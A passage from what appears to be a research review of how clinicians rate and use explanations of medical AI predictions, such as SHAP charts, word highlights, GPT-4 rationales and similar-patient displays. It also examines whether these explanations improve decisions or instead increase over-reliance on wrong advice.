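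Fifteen participants liked the rationales best, 12 preferred the LIME highlights, and nobody chose the attention highlights. The rationales were also the only format that nobody rated negatively on whether it was understandable or reasonable. Eighteen participants agreed that the rationales increased confidence, compared with 12 for the LIME highlights.

Text came first here too, but a split of 15 to 12 could easily be due to chance. Coloured words did much better than in the psychosis study, perhaps because an admission note is normally much shorter than an interview transcript and Hou and Wang coloured only the highest-scoring words. Single words can also mean more in intensive care than in a psychosis interview, where "voices" means little until the reader knows who heard them. One participant praised the highlighting of "intubated" and "unresponsive", which suggest severe illness even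 out of context.

Time may also matter. One participant said that highlights save time, while rationales offer deeper reasoning for people who can spare a few minutes. The survey only weakly supports this. Nine of the 12 participants who preferred LIME said it would save considerable or significant time, but so did ten of the 15 who preferred rationales.

Which words were highlighted seems to have mattered more than the highlighting itself. Fourteen participants said that the words LIME highlighted matched their own thinking, whereas 21 complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome. Some objected to colour on words like "of" and "with". LIME can also highlight such words, as Miok and colleagues found. Clinicians might also rate a psychosis heatmap full of coloured function words poorly, more because of those words than because of the format.

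Hou and Wang checked the examples beforehand to make sure they contained nothing obviously incorrect or irrelevant. This probably helped the rationales most, because a language model's most dangerous fault is inventing details, and participants were unlikely to see any invented ones. The survey therefore shows how clinicians respond to good rationales, but not how they would respond to the bad ones they would also see in a clinic.

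The rationales also had no direct connection to the prediction, because GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome but had no access to the classifier's workings. The narratives in the psychosis study at least started from a passage SHAP had selected.

Participants could not have detected this problem, and the survey did not ask them to. Fifteen described the rationales as accurate, but Hou and Wang define this theme as agreement with clinicians' expectations and thought processes, which is plausibility. Other clinicians seem to apply the same standard. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes the development of a tool that predicts a complication of bleeding around the brain. The developers emphasised interpretability while the clinicians looked for clinical plausibility, which led to tension over how useful the SHAP explanations were.

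Some participants wanted more support for the rationales, such as confidence levels, percentages and references to treatment protocols, and one called the reasoning about a medication allergy weak. The material in the prompt can also change how much experts like the result. In *TT-XAI*, Miok and colleagues had a language model explain long hospital stays, either from the full note alone or from the note with a list of extracted key terms. Blinded experts preferred the explanations written with the key terms. A survey that tests a single narrative is therefore also testing the prompt used to write it.

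### Similar patients

Participants in the intensive-care survey had mixed views on being shown similar patients. More of them said that similar patients or rationales increased their trust than said the same about either kind of highlighting. Hou and Wang suggest that earlier cases work as evidence because clinicians already rely on past experience. Seven participants thought seeing similar patients would help with clinical tasks such as planning treatment.

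Yet showing similar patients was the least popular format for use in practice. Hou and Wang give its average rank as 4 out of 4, which would mean every participant put it last. This is hard to reconcile with the first choices, because rationales and LIME account for 27 of the 32 and attention highlights for none. The other five participants either preferred similar patients or gave no answer. The average may be rounded, but the format was clearly unpopular. Fourteen participants wanted better explanations from it, including closer matches, and reading three more patients' notes takes time.

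The trust it earned may also be misplaced, because the program retrieved only patients who had the outcome the model predicted. If the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the clinician would see three similar patients who had died, even if patients who had survived were a closer match. Almost any prediction would therefore look well supported. Showing the closest patients whatever their outcome would fix this, and would sometimes give the clinician a good reason to doubt the model.

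Doctors were more positive in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (2022), where the model predicts diagnoses by comparing passages in an admission note with passages from the notes of typical earlier patients. Two doctors rated the typical patient as helpful for 17 of 23 main diagnoses. The display puts matching passages side by side, so the reader doesn't have to search through whole records. The doctors only had to say whether the typical patient helped, not rank it against anything quicker to read.

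### Highlighted evidence for a diagnosis

The same two doctors judged highlighted words for 203 diagnoses in 20 patients. They found the words mostly relevant for 150 diagnoses, partly relevant for 25 and hardly relevant for 28. The highlights came from attention weights, which did worst in the intensive-care survey.

The two kinds of attention differ, however. This model learns separate attention weights for each diagnosis and bases its prediction on the words they select. Hou and Wang took general attention weights from inside a BERT-type model, which probably have a looser connection to the prediction. The raters' tasks also differed, and a word can more easily be relevant to a diagnosis than useful to a busy nurse. Both groups noticed the same fault in the highlights that failed. The cases that doctors rated "partially" or "hardly" relevant often included function words or punctuation.

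The doctors' ratings look less reassuring when divided by whether the model was right:

| Model's prediction | Diagnoses | Highlights mostly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted | 88 | 89% |
| Predicted but not in the record | 71 | 70% |
| In the record but not predicted | 44 | 50% |

The doctors found relevant information in the highlights for 50 of the 71 false alarms, so a clinician who accepted every prediction with relevant highlights would have accepted all 50. Some of these may not have been real errors, because hospital records often leave out common conditions, and a patient can have risk factors for a disease without developing it.

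Clinicians have also rated highlighted text for diagnosis coding, in which a person or program assigns standard codes to a hospital stay for purposes such as billing. Short excerpts suit this task because the note often names the condition outright. In *Extend and Explain* (2022), two clinicians reviewed blocks of text chosen by an explanation method, and the most obvious reason they found a block informative was that it named the diagnosis.

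A plain word search can produce excerpts that a physician finds about as informative as those from an attention-based model. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, showed a physician excerpts for 100 predicted codes, each a four-word phrase with five words of context on either side. The physician rated 46 excerpts from their attention-based model as informative and 22 as highly informative. Another method ignored the model and picked the phrase most similar to the code's official description. The physician rated 48 of its excerpts as informative and 20 as highly informative.

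Mullenbach and colleagues point out that the word search had an unfair advantage because they left out cases where it found no match, about 12% of the test data. Even so, the physician found text chosen without any reference to the model about as informative as the text the model had relied on, so such ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Who does the rating

How informative an explanation seems can depend on the rater's expertise. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) had six professional medical coders and two people without coding experience judge 3,813 excerpts from each of two methods. The lay raters found 80% of the excerpts based on attention weights at least informative, compared with 62% for the professionals. The other method took its excerpts from simple linear models trained to imitate the main model.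 The lay raters found 57% of these informative, compared with 9% for the professionals.

Kim and colleagues might have judged the second method mediocre but usable if they had asked only lay raters. The professional coders rejected more than nine in ten of its excerpts. These coders are not clinicians, and the two lay raters may not be typical, but a gap this wide is a reason not to pool ratings from people with different training. Fong and colleagues combined psychiatrists with research assistants, and Hou and Wang combined nurses with doctors. Neither paper reports the scores for each format by profession, so a format with a middling average could have suited one group and not the other.

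Even highly experienced clinicians may not choose the same evidence. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (2018), three physicians with 15, 22 and 32 years of experience independently marked the evidence for diagnosis codes in 25 cases. Their marks in the text had an average overlap score of only 0.28, partly because two of them tended to mark keywords while the third marked whole sentences. The physicians were not asked which format they preferred, but the first two might prefer a heatmap and the third a sentence extract.

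Phrases may be a reasonable compromise. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) had medical professionals mark evidence in 150 discharge summaries, using words, phrases, and full or partial sentences. The marked passages averaged 5.4 tokens, which is long enough for "denies hearing voices at night" and much shorter than a typical narrative. None of the seven options in the psychosis questionnaire used short phrases, although four of the written comments included requests for more concise formats.

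Li and colleagues also asked language models to find the passages that supported each code. The best model, Gemini 2 Flash, selected passages that agreed quite well with those the professionals had marked. But Gemini was given the code and had to find text to justify it, much as GPT-4 generated arguments for a predicted outcome in the intensive-care survey. The agreement therefore doesn't show which evidence a separate classifier used.

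### Triage and suicide risk

There is less evidence from emergency triage. The review *Applications of natural language processing at emergency department triage* found few attempts to make a text model's output interpretable. It describes one model that shades the parts of a triage note according to their weight, which gives staff an initial "sense check". It also concludes that nobody yet knows whether clinicians in routine practice will accept a model that can't explain its output.

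For suicide risk, *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* (2022) argues that highlighted words can offer useful cues but leave a clinician unsure why the model selected some words and not others. This criticism comes from the researchers, not from clinicians' ratings. Their alternative shows the path through screening questions that led to the result, with entries such as "Wish to be dead (no)". It resembles the structured table that three of the psychosis experts wanted, and it would state a denial explicitly, which a word bar plot may not.

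## Can clinicians read SHAP charts when the features are clinical measurements?

The experts in the psychosis study gave the word-level bar plot their lowest scores. Either clinicians find SHAP charts hard to read, or single words make poor labels for the bars. Studies of other medical models can help decide between these explanations, because they all use similar charts labelled with clinical variables, such as blood pressure or age, instead of words from free text.

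A respiratory rate of 32 breaths a minute has a unit and a normal range, and a doctor knows what can cause it. The word "voices" is more ambiguous because it could come from a symptom, a denial or the interviewer's question. If clinicians read SHAP bars well when the labels are measurements, their trouble with token charts more likely comes from the words than from the bars.

### A near-perfect score for a sepsis tool

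The most favourable result comes from *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026). The tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, uses up to 22 measurements to estimate whether a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or will develop it within 24 hours. Fifteen nurses and 15 providers (doctors and others who diagnose and prescribe) each completed eight assessments, in which they saw the tool's interface for real cases, with and without SHAP values.

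The 30 clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). Each clinician made eight assessments, so at least 25 of them made no mistakes. In all 240 assessments, they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result, and all 30 preferred the interface with SHAP values.

The study's abstract doesn't say what counted as a correct interpretation, so it's unclear what the 98% measures. A clinician can name the measurement with the longest bar just by comparing lengths, but explaining what the length represents requires knowing that a SHAP value is an average over many combinations of the other measurements. Hardly anyone would get 98% on the explanation without training.

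Clinicians could also have given some correct answers without reading the chart. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) reports that procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, has the largest average SHAP value of the tool's 22 inputs. A nurse who ignored the bars and named the most alarming infection marker would often be right. The white blood cell count would be a better test of whether clinicians read the chart, because it is one of the four signs in an older sepsis checklist but has the smallest average SHAP value of the 22. A clinician who correctly reported that it had hardly affected the score would almost certainly have used the chart.

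Watson and at least three co-authors work for Prenosis, the company behind the tool, according to the affiliations in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026). That later paper cites the SHAP study as validating the tool's interpretability. The company also had a regulatory reason to care about the result. When it authorised the tool, the FDA, the US medical regulator, listed "incorrect interpretation of device results" among the risks to patients and named human factors assessment as one of the remedies.

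These ties matter most for the choice of questions, because easy questions would produce a high score even if everyone reported the answers accurately. The clinicians' unanimous preference is also less impressive than it sounds, because the alternative was the same interface without an explanation.

### Bars for seven blood values

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation in interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one internist in Germany. The interviews were about a prototype that predicts decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, from seven blood values. Each participant saw one patient's prediction explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of "what-if" scenarios, and a short text rule based on two of the seven values.

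Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. Ten praised its bars, colours or layout, and eight said it gave a good overview. One cardiologist said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text", whereas the psychosis experts' scores suggest the opposite. But the text in this study contained much less information than the chart, and ten participants found the two-value rule too obvious or too simple to add much. In the psychosis study, the narratives contained more information than the word plot. Clinicians in both studies may therefore have been choosing the fuller explanation as much as the format.

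Participants had more trouble with the chart's axis than with its bars. Several did not understand the labels or units at first, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation resolved the confusion. Seven of the 15 participants showed a misunderstanding of this general kind at some point, while 14 said that the chart improved their understanding of the prediction. At least six therefore found the chart helpful despite such a misunderstanding.

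Participants also wanted to see the normal range for each blood value. A long bar for potassium shows that the potassium result moved the predicted risk, but not whether the result was high, low or normal. Some also wanted trends, since a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. The sepsis tool's sample report partly meets the request for normal ranges by printing abnormal values in red, with an arrow pointing up or down. Words have no normal range, so readers of a word plot need to see the rest of the sentence instead.

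The interviews provide little evidence of how clinicians would handle a surprising chart. Two cardiologists had checked the explanations for plausibility beforehand, and the chart gave most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. Ten participants said the chart agreed with their clinical judgment. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians rated SHAP explanations on seven statements, and the statement that the important features fitted clinical experience had the highest average rating, 4.60. Such ratings may partly reflect approval of the model's reasons. The cardiovascular staff answered no questions with right or wrong answers, so their interviews don't measure how accurately they read the bars.

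### The same kind of variables in three displays

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the choice of chart affects how readable an explanation is, even when the variables are named. The models it used come from an Italian project called ALFABETO and predict whether a patient with COVID-19 should go to hospital or stay at home. Their inputs include age, breathing problems, other illnesses, two blood tests and features of the chest X-ray.

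Five infectious-disease specialists and five emergency doctors watched a training video and then judged ten real cases each. Every case came with three explanations:

- SHAP bars for a complex model.
- A small decision tree that imitates the same model for similar patients.
- A Bayesian network, a separate model whose diagram links the variables by probabilities.

The doctors rated SHAP highest for being understandable and for helping them decide, and the Bayesian network lowest. All three displays used the same clinical variables, so familiar labels don't make every display readable. Two of the doctors, who thought aloud as they worked, spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP bars, 20 to 30 seconds on the network and more than 30 seconds on the tree. The bar chart seems to be one of the easier ways to explain a prediction, so bars are less likely to have been the main problem in the psychosis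 study.

Infectious-disease clinicians preferred SHAP in 36 of their 50 choices, and emergency clinicians in 22 of 50. The paper reports these results as 72% and 44% of clinicians, but each group had only five people, so the percentages must be shares of choices. The emergency doctors chose the decision tree 18 times, and the one who spoke aloud said it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Two doctors rated each case independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the displays. How readable an explanation seems therefore depends a good deal on the reader.

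Despite the high ratings, the doctors failed to spot most of the model's mistakes. The model was wrong in half of the cases, but the doctors agreed with 86% of its predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. They knew that some predictions were wrong, but they always saw the correct ones first, which may have built up their confidence.

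"Wrong" here means that the prediction differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, and many of these cases were probably borderline. The doctors gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations, and there was no comparison group without explanations, so the result can't be attributed to SHAP. It does show that a doctor can call a chart understandable and still accept a prediction that contradicts the hospital's decision.

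### Reading a bar and knowing what it measures

Rago and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in 94 members of the public and 69 medical students in the UK. Each participant read about four fictitious patients, each with an estimated risk of stomach or gullet cancer. SHAP charts explained two of the risk estimates, and the leave-one-out method explained the other two. Half the participants saw the leave-one-out explanations as charts and half saw them as text.

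Most participants could find the most important feature, with 86% of the students and 72% of the public naming it correctly for at least three of the four patients. Both groups did much worse when asked what the percentages meant. The chance of picking the right definition of a SHAP percentage from four options, converted from the published odds, was about 32% for the public and 24% for the students, where guessing would give 25%. For the leave-one-out percentages, it was 24% for the public and 39% for the students, and only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing.

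The test was hard because the correct description of SHAP was abstract and one of the wrong answers, that the percentage is the feature's portion of the predicted risk, is a natural way to read a bar marked with a percentage. The estimates are also imprecise, and the students' true figure for SHAP could be as high as 47%. But participants had seen a short description of the percentages next to each explanation, which is more help than many clinical displays offer.

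A doctor who reads a SHAP bar as the amount of risk due to a symptom could underestimate how much the prediction depends on that symptom. For the fictitious patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the leave-one-out value for difficulty swallowing is 30.8 percentage points. The SHAP bar for difficulty swallowing is almost certainly much shorter, because the SHAP values divide at most 31.9 points among all the features, including age, smoking and indigestion.

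Participants also rated how well they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10. The table shows the differences between formats.

| Comparison | What changes | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out text against SHAP chart | Content and format | +0.80 (significant) | +0.67 (significant) |
| Leave-one-out chart against SHAP chart | Content only | +0.04 | +0.51 |
| Leave-one-out text against leave-one-out chart | Format only | +1.06 (significant) | −0.09 |

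Both groups found the text easier to understand than the SHAP chart. For the public, this seems to be because the explanation was in words, since the leave-one-out chart did no better than the SHAP chart. The students' ratings don't support that conclusion, because they rated the leave-one-out method about equally as text and as a chart. However, that estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be most of a point in either direction.

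Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP as text because they thought no simple sentence could describe a SHAP value fairly. The experiment therefore can't show whether SHAP would have worked better in words, and it separates the effect of format from that of content only for the leave-one-out method. The students were the closest group to clinicians in the study, but their average age was 22 and most had never heard much about medical algorithms. Experienced doctors might be better at judging whether a bar makes medical sense, but they have no obvious advantage in knowing what SHAP averages over.

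### When a measurement is as cryptic as a word

Clinical variables can also make poor labels. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* describes a model that predicts whether a child in intensive care will die in hospital. It uses 146 features, many of them calculated from other measurements. A nurse may need as long to decode the label "Cr change from min > 0.35" as a psychiatrist needs to work out what "voices" refers to. The label means that creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest reading.

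Twenty-one intensive-care nurses and physicians in three focus groups saw five versions of a SHAP display. Some versions had a bar for each feature, while others combined all the features based on the same measurement, such as creatinine, into one bar. The participants preferred the combined bars, with the separate features available when they pointed at a bar. They also preferred plainer labels, such as "Cr has increased since minimum value", and percentages rather than odds.

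Letting clinicians point at a bar to see its parts would also help with the symptom-domain plot, where strong evidence for and against risk can cancel out. The plot could stay short without hiding the evidence on either side. Among the participants, however, nurses tended to favour simple, fixed displays, while physicians wanted more control.

Participants had mixed opinions on the type of chart, but some found the single strip of the force plot confusing, so the researchers chose separate bars for their final design. They also showed the average risk for all patients beside the prediction, because participants said a predicted risk of 40% would worry them more if they knew the usual risk was 2%.

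Some of the participants' concerns were about context missing from the bars. For example, a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, can raise the predicted risk of death, but a low score is expected and much less worrying in a sedated child. Showing the coma score without the sedation is misleading in the same way as showing "voices" without the "not". However, a doctor at the bedside usually knows about the sedation, while a clinician who hasn't read the interview doesn't know that the patient denied hearing voices.

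The discussions and questionnaires covered preferences, and nobody checked whether participants read the charts correctly. The researchers also recruited participants through one author's professional contacts. But the complaints were specific, and most were about missing or badly named information rather than the bars.

### The words or the chart?

Most of the problem with word plots seems to be the words. Clinicians in several specialties found SHAP bars quick and useful when each bar stood for something they already knew how to interpret. The psychosis experts also rated SHAP bars higher when the labels were symptoms than when they were words. This is stronger evidence than any comparison between separate studies, because the same people rated both plots for the same system. However, the symptom plot also combined the values differently.

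Training may explain some of the gap between studies. The Italian doctors had a video and the German staff had an interviewer who introduced each display, whereas the psychosis experts looked at each format only briefly. Some of them might have liked the word plot better if someone had explained the bars, but the plot would still have shown words without the sentences they came from.

A smaller part of the problem comes from the chart itself and would remain if the labels changed. Several cardiovascular staff found the axis unclear, and medical students could not reliably say what a SHAP percentage meant. This confusion does limited harm with measurements, because the doctor can look up the potassium result and judge it independently, but it does more harm with words, because a tall bar for "voices" looks like a finding about the patient. Replacing single words with short phrases would help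 most, but the display would still need a plain note on what the bars measure and which baseline they start from.

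## Do the formats clinicians trust lead to better decisions?

The experts who rated the psychosis displays were not asked to make decisions about patients, and no published experiment seems to have measured decisions made with SHAP values for words. The closest evidence comes from experiments on blood orders, chest X-rays, skin photographs, ultrasound scans and drug doses. In several of these experiments, clinicians favoured explanations that did not make them more accurate.

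### Trust, acceptance and correct decisions

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while acceptance is an action, such as changing a dose after seeing a model's advice. Neither guarantees the correct decision that the patient needs. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Some suggestions were unsafe, so more changes would not necessarily have meant better decisions.

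When the decision is a number, researchers often measure acceptance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of red blood cells for an operation, the system recommends 6, and the surgeon settles on 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.75. Keeping the order at 2 would give 0, and changing it to 6 would give 1. If the surgeon reacted against the advice and ordered only 1 unit, the result would be −0.25. The measure is undefined when the first judgement equals the advice, because the denominator is zero.

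The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the weight of advice is 0.75 whether the patient needs 6 units or 2. If the patient needs 6, the surgeon's revision cuts the shortfall from 4 units to 1. If the patient needs 2, it turns a correct order into one that is 3 units too high.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, add the missing comparison with the truth. They count a move towards the advice as appropriate if the advice was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and as over-reliance if the advice was further away. Keeping the first estimate when the advice was closer counts as under-reliance. By this standard, the surgeon whose patient needed 2 units relied too much on the system, and the surgeon whose patient needed 6 did not.

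### Blood orders with three displays

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur and colleagues (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians on a system that predicts how much blood a patient will need for chest surgery. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), the system's SHAP display highlights the three most influential features. These features describe the patient and are not words from a text.

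Each clinician made a decision, saw the system's advice and then decided again. They worked through six written cases with each of three displays, and the order of the displays varied between clinicians. The trust and satisfaction scores in the table are questionnaire totals, and usability is scored from 0 to 100.

| Average | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and a clinical explanation |
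|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every measure rose when Hur and colleagues added SHAP to the bare result, and rose again when they added a clinical explanation. Weight of advice rose by 0.11 with SHAP and by another 0.12 with the explanation, reaching 0.73. But they never showed the explanation without SHAP, so the experiment doesn't show that words work better than a chart. We don't know whether the explanation would have reached 0.73 on its own.

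Some of the difference in satisfaction was also inevitable, because the questionnaire measures satisfaction with an explanation and the result-only display didn't have one.

Trust and acceptance usually rose together, but not among clinicians in surgical departments. Their trust rose from 25.1 to 29.0 and then to 30.9, much as it did for everyone else, but their weight of advice went only from 0.48 to 0.50 and then to 0.58, which was not a significant change. In emergency departments, weight of advice went from 0.43 to 0.83. Surgeons presumably have firmer views on how much blood an operation needs, so they may have liked the explanation without seeing it as a reason to change their order. However, there were only about 20 of them, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

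Hur and colleagues compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but did not test whether the final orders were closer to what patients needed. A display that leads clinicians to follow the system more closely is an improvement if the system predicts blood use better than they do, but it could do harm when the system is wrong. For example, if a clinician's first order is correct and the advice is 4 units too high, the final order is 2 units too high at a weight of 0.50 on the advice and almost 3 units too high at 0.73.

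### Chest X-rays with advice that was often wrong

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had already shown this danger in *Fool Me Once?*. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap over the image, with a written explanation, and with both. Kayser and colleagues chose cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time, and told participants that each display came from a different AI model, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

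Participants liked the written explanations best, with an average rank of 1.85 out of 4. Text with a heatmap came next at 2.05, followed by no explanation at 2.98 and the heatmap alone at 3.11. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, even though the two were equally accurate.

When the AI's advice was wrong, people made the least accurate decisions with text alone, the format they liked best. Their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when shown text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. Agreeing more often helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, and accuracy in those cases was 6.6 points higher with text alone than with the heatmap. Across all cases, the gains and losses cancelled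 out. No display was significantly better than any other, including the one with no explanation.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the advice was right. An explanation could, for example, correctly report a shadow low in the left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation.

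Combining text with a heatmap helped most when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one, which could reveal the error. In these cases, accuracy was 7.1 points higher with the combination than with text alone, 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a result just short of statistical significance.

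Kayser and colleagues call the combination the most useful format. That is fair for the matched cases, but a clinician can't know in advance which cases those are. Matched cases may be more common in practice than in the experiment, which would favour the combination. Wrong advice usually comes with worse explanations, but the researchers picked their cases to include every level of explanation quality about equally.

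The result offers some support for the hybrid formats that the psychosis experts liked, but image heatmaps are only loosely comparable to coloured text. The X-ray heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a classifier's gradients to mark influential regions of an image. The reader still has to work out whether a shadow, a rib or a medical device in the marked region influenced the classifier. A coloured word has a meaning of its own, and its red or blue shows which way it moved the prediction. A doctor can also take in an X-ray and its heatmap almost at once, whereas a coloured interview transcript takes a long time to read.

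The X-ray heatmap may have helped because it let participants compare a sentence with the part of the X-ray it described. A bar chart of symptom domains doesn't allow that comparison for a narrative about an interview. Printing the narrative beside the coloured passage it came from would be a closer equivalent, but Fong and colleagues did not test that format.

### Skin photographs and medical training

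Doctors and the public may respond differently to the same kinds of explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint that *Nature Medicine* later published under a different title on 4 August 2026.

The 623 members of the public each saw 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases in their own words, with help from an AI that was correct about 79% of the time.

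Each participant saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three additions: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, wrote the explanations. It received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, and had to justify the diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. Like the rationales in the intensive-care survey, its text was not based on the classifier's workings. The prompt also restricted it to criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the tone more confident.

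For the public, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice grew together. If explanations had helped people tell good advice from bad, the losses would have shrunk as the gains grew. With every display, the loss on wrong advice was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain on right advice. The written explanation seems to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

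The written explanation had the highest overall gain because the AI was usually right, although the overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, the written explanation would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. However, this calculation treats all errors as equal, and missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

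The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever display they used. Xu and colleagues see this as resilience, which is probably partly right. But accuracy also had little room to fall, because without AI the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

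A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that training helps. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did. After adjustment for other differences, the share who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher among students.

The doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. The 8.1-point difference is not significant, and the plausible range runs from about 21 points worse with the explanation to 4 points better. Doctors who used the explanation did have a better sense of when they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI. For the public, written explanations made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

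### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in the skin study gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's answer immediately, then reconsidered each image with that answer hidden. The two groups ended up equally accurate on average.

Seeing the AI first seemed to make people more dependent on it. Among the public, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by an average of 8.4 points, though this was not significant. The largest increase among doctors was 19.0 points, in the group with written explanations. This suggests that doctors' resistance to persuasive text depends partly on having formed their own opinion first. But the 153 doctors were divided into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points amounts to only three or four doctors.

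Two press accounts made the findings on doctors sound firmer than they are. Zewe's article for MIT's news office, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) repeated this, and neither account mentions that the difference was not significant. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gave the figures, 17.7 and 25.8, with that caveat, which agrees with the preprint.

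However, DHInsights wrongly described the poor explanations as intentionally low in quality. Xu and colleagues generated each explanation in a single attempt and had three dermatologists rate the results. Zewe and HospiMedica International also reported that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint supports a narrower claim, that the advantage of written explanations over heatmaps and similar images was clearest among explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly. This comparison between formats doesn't show that people found bad text more convincing than good text.

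### What clinicians report and what they do

In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and one trainee doctor estimated foetal age from images of the head, without taking measurements. They judged 65 images without help, then 65 with a model's estimates, and finally 65 with both estimates and explanations. Each explanation used heatmaps to match parts of the image to parts of earlier scans.

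The average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its estimates and 14.3 days with explanations. The estimates reduced the error substantially, but the further reduction with explanations was not statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so participants would on average have done better to copy it. Relying more on the advice would have helped here, unlike in the X-ray cases where the advice was wrong. Yet the explanations raised the weight of advice only from 0.65 to 0.71, which was not significant either.

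The explanations did not increase trust. Agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, though this change could be due to chance. Participants also became slightly more confident in their own estimates. One participant found the explanations very confusing, and another saw no need for them if the algorithm had already proved accurate.

Individual participants differed widely from these averages. After the explanations appeared, one participant went from agreeing with the model 49% of the time to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two others agreed with the model every time, with or without explanations. The change in participants' average error ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

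Participants' opinions afterwards were more informative, since those who said the explanations had helped were mostly the ones whose estimates had improved. This result is tentative because there were only ten participants, but it suggests clinicians can sometimes tell whether an explanation helps them.

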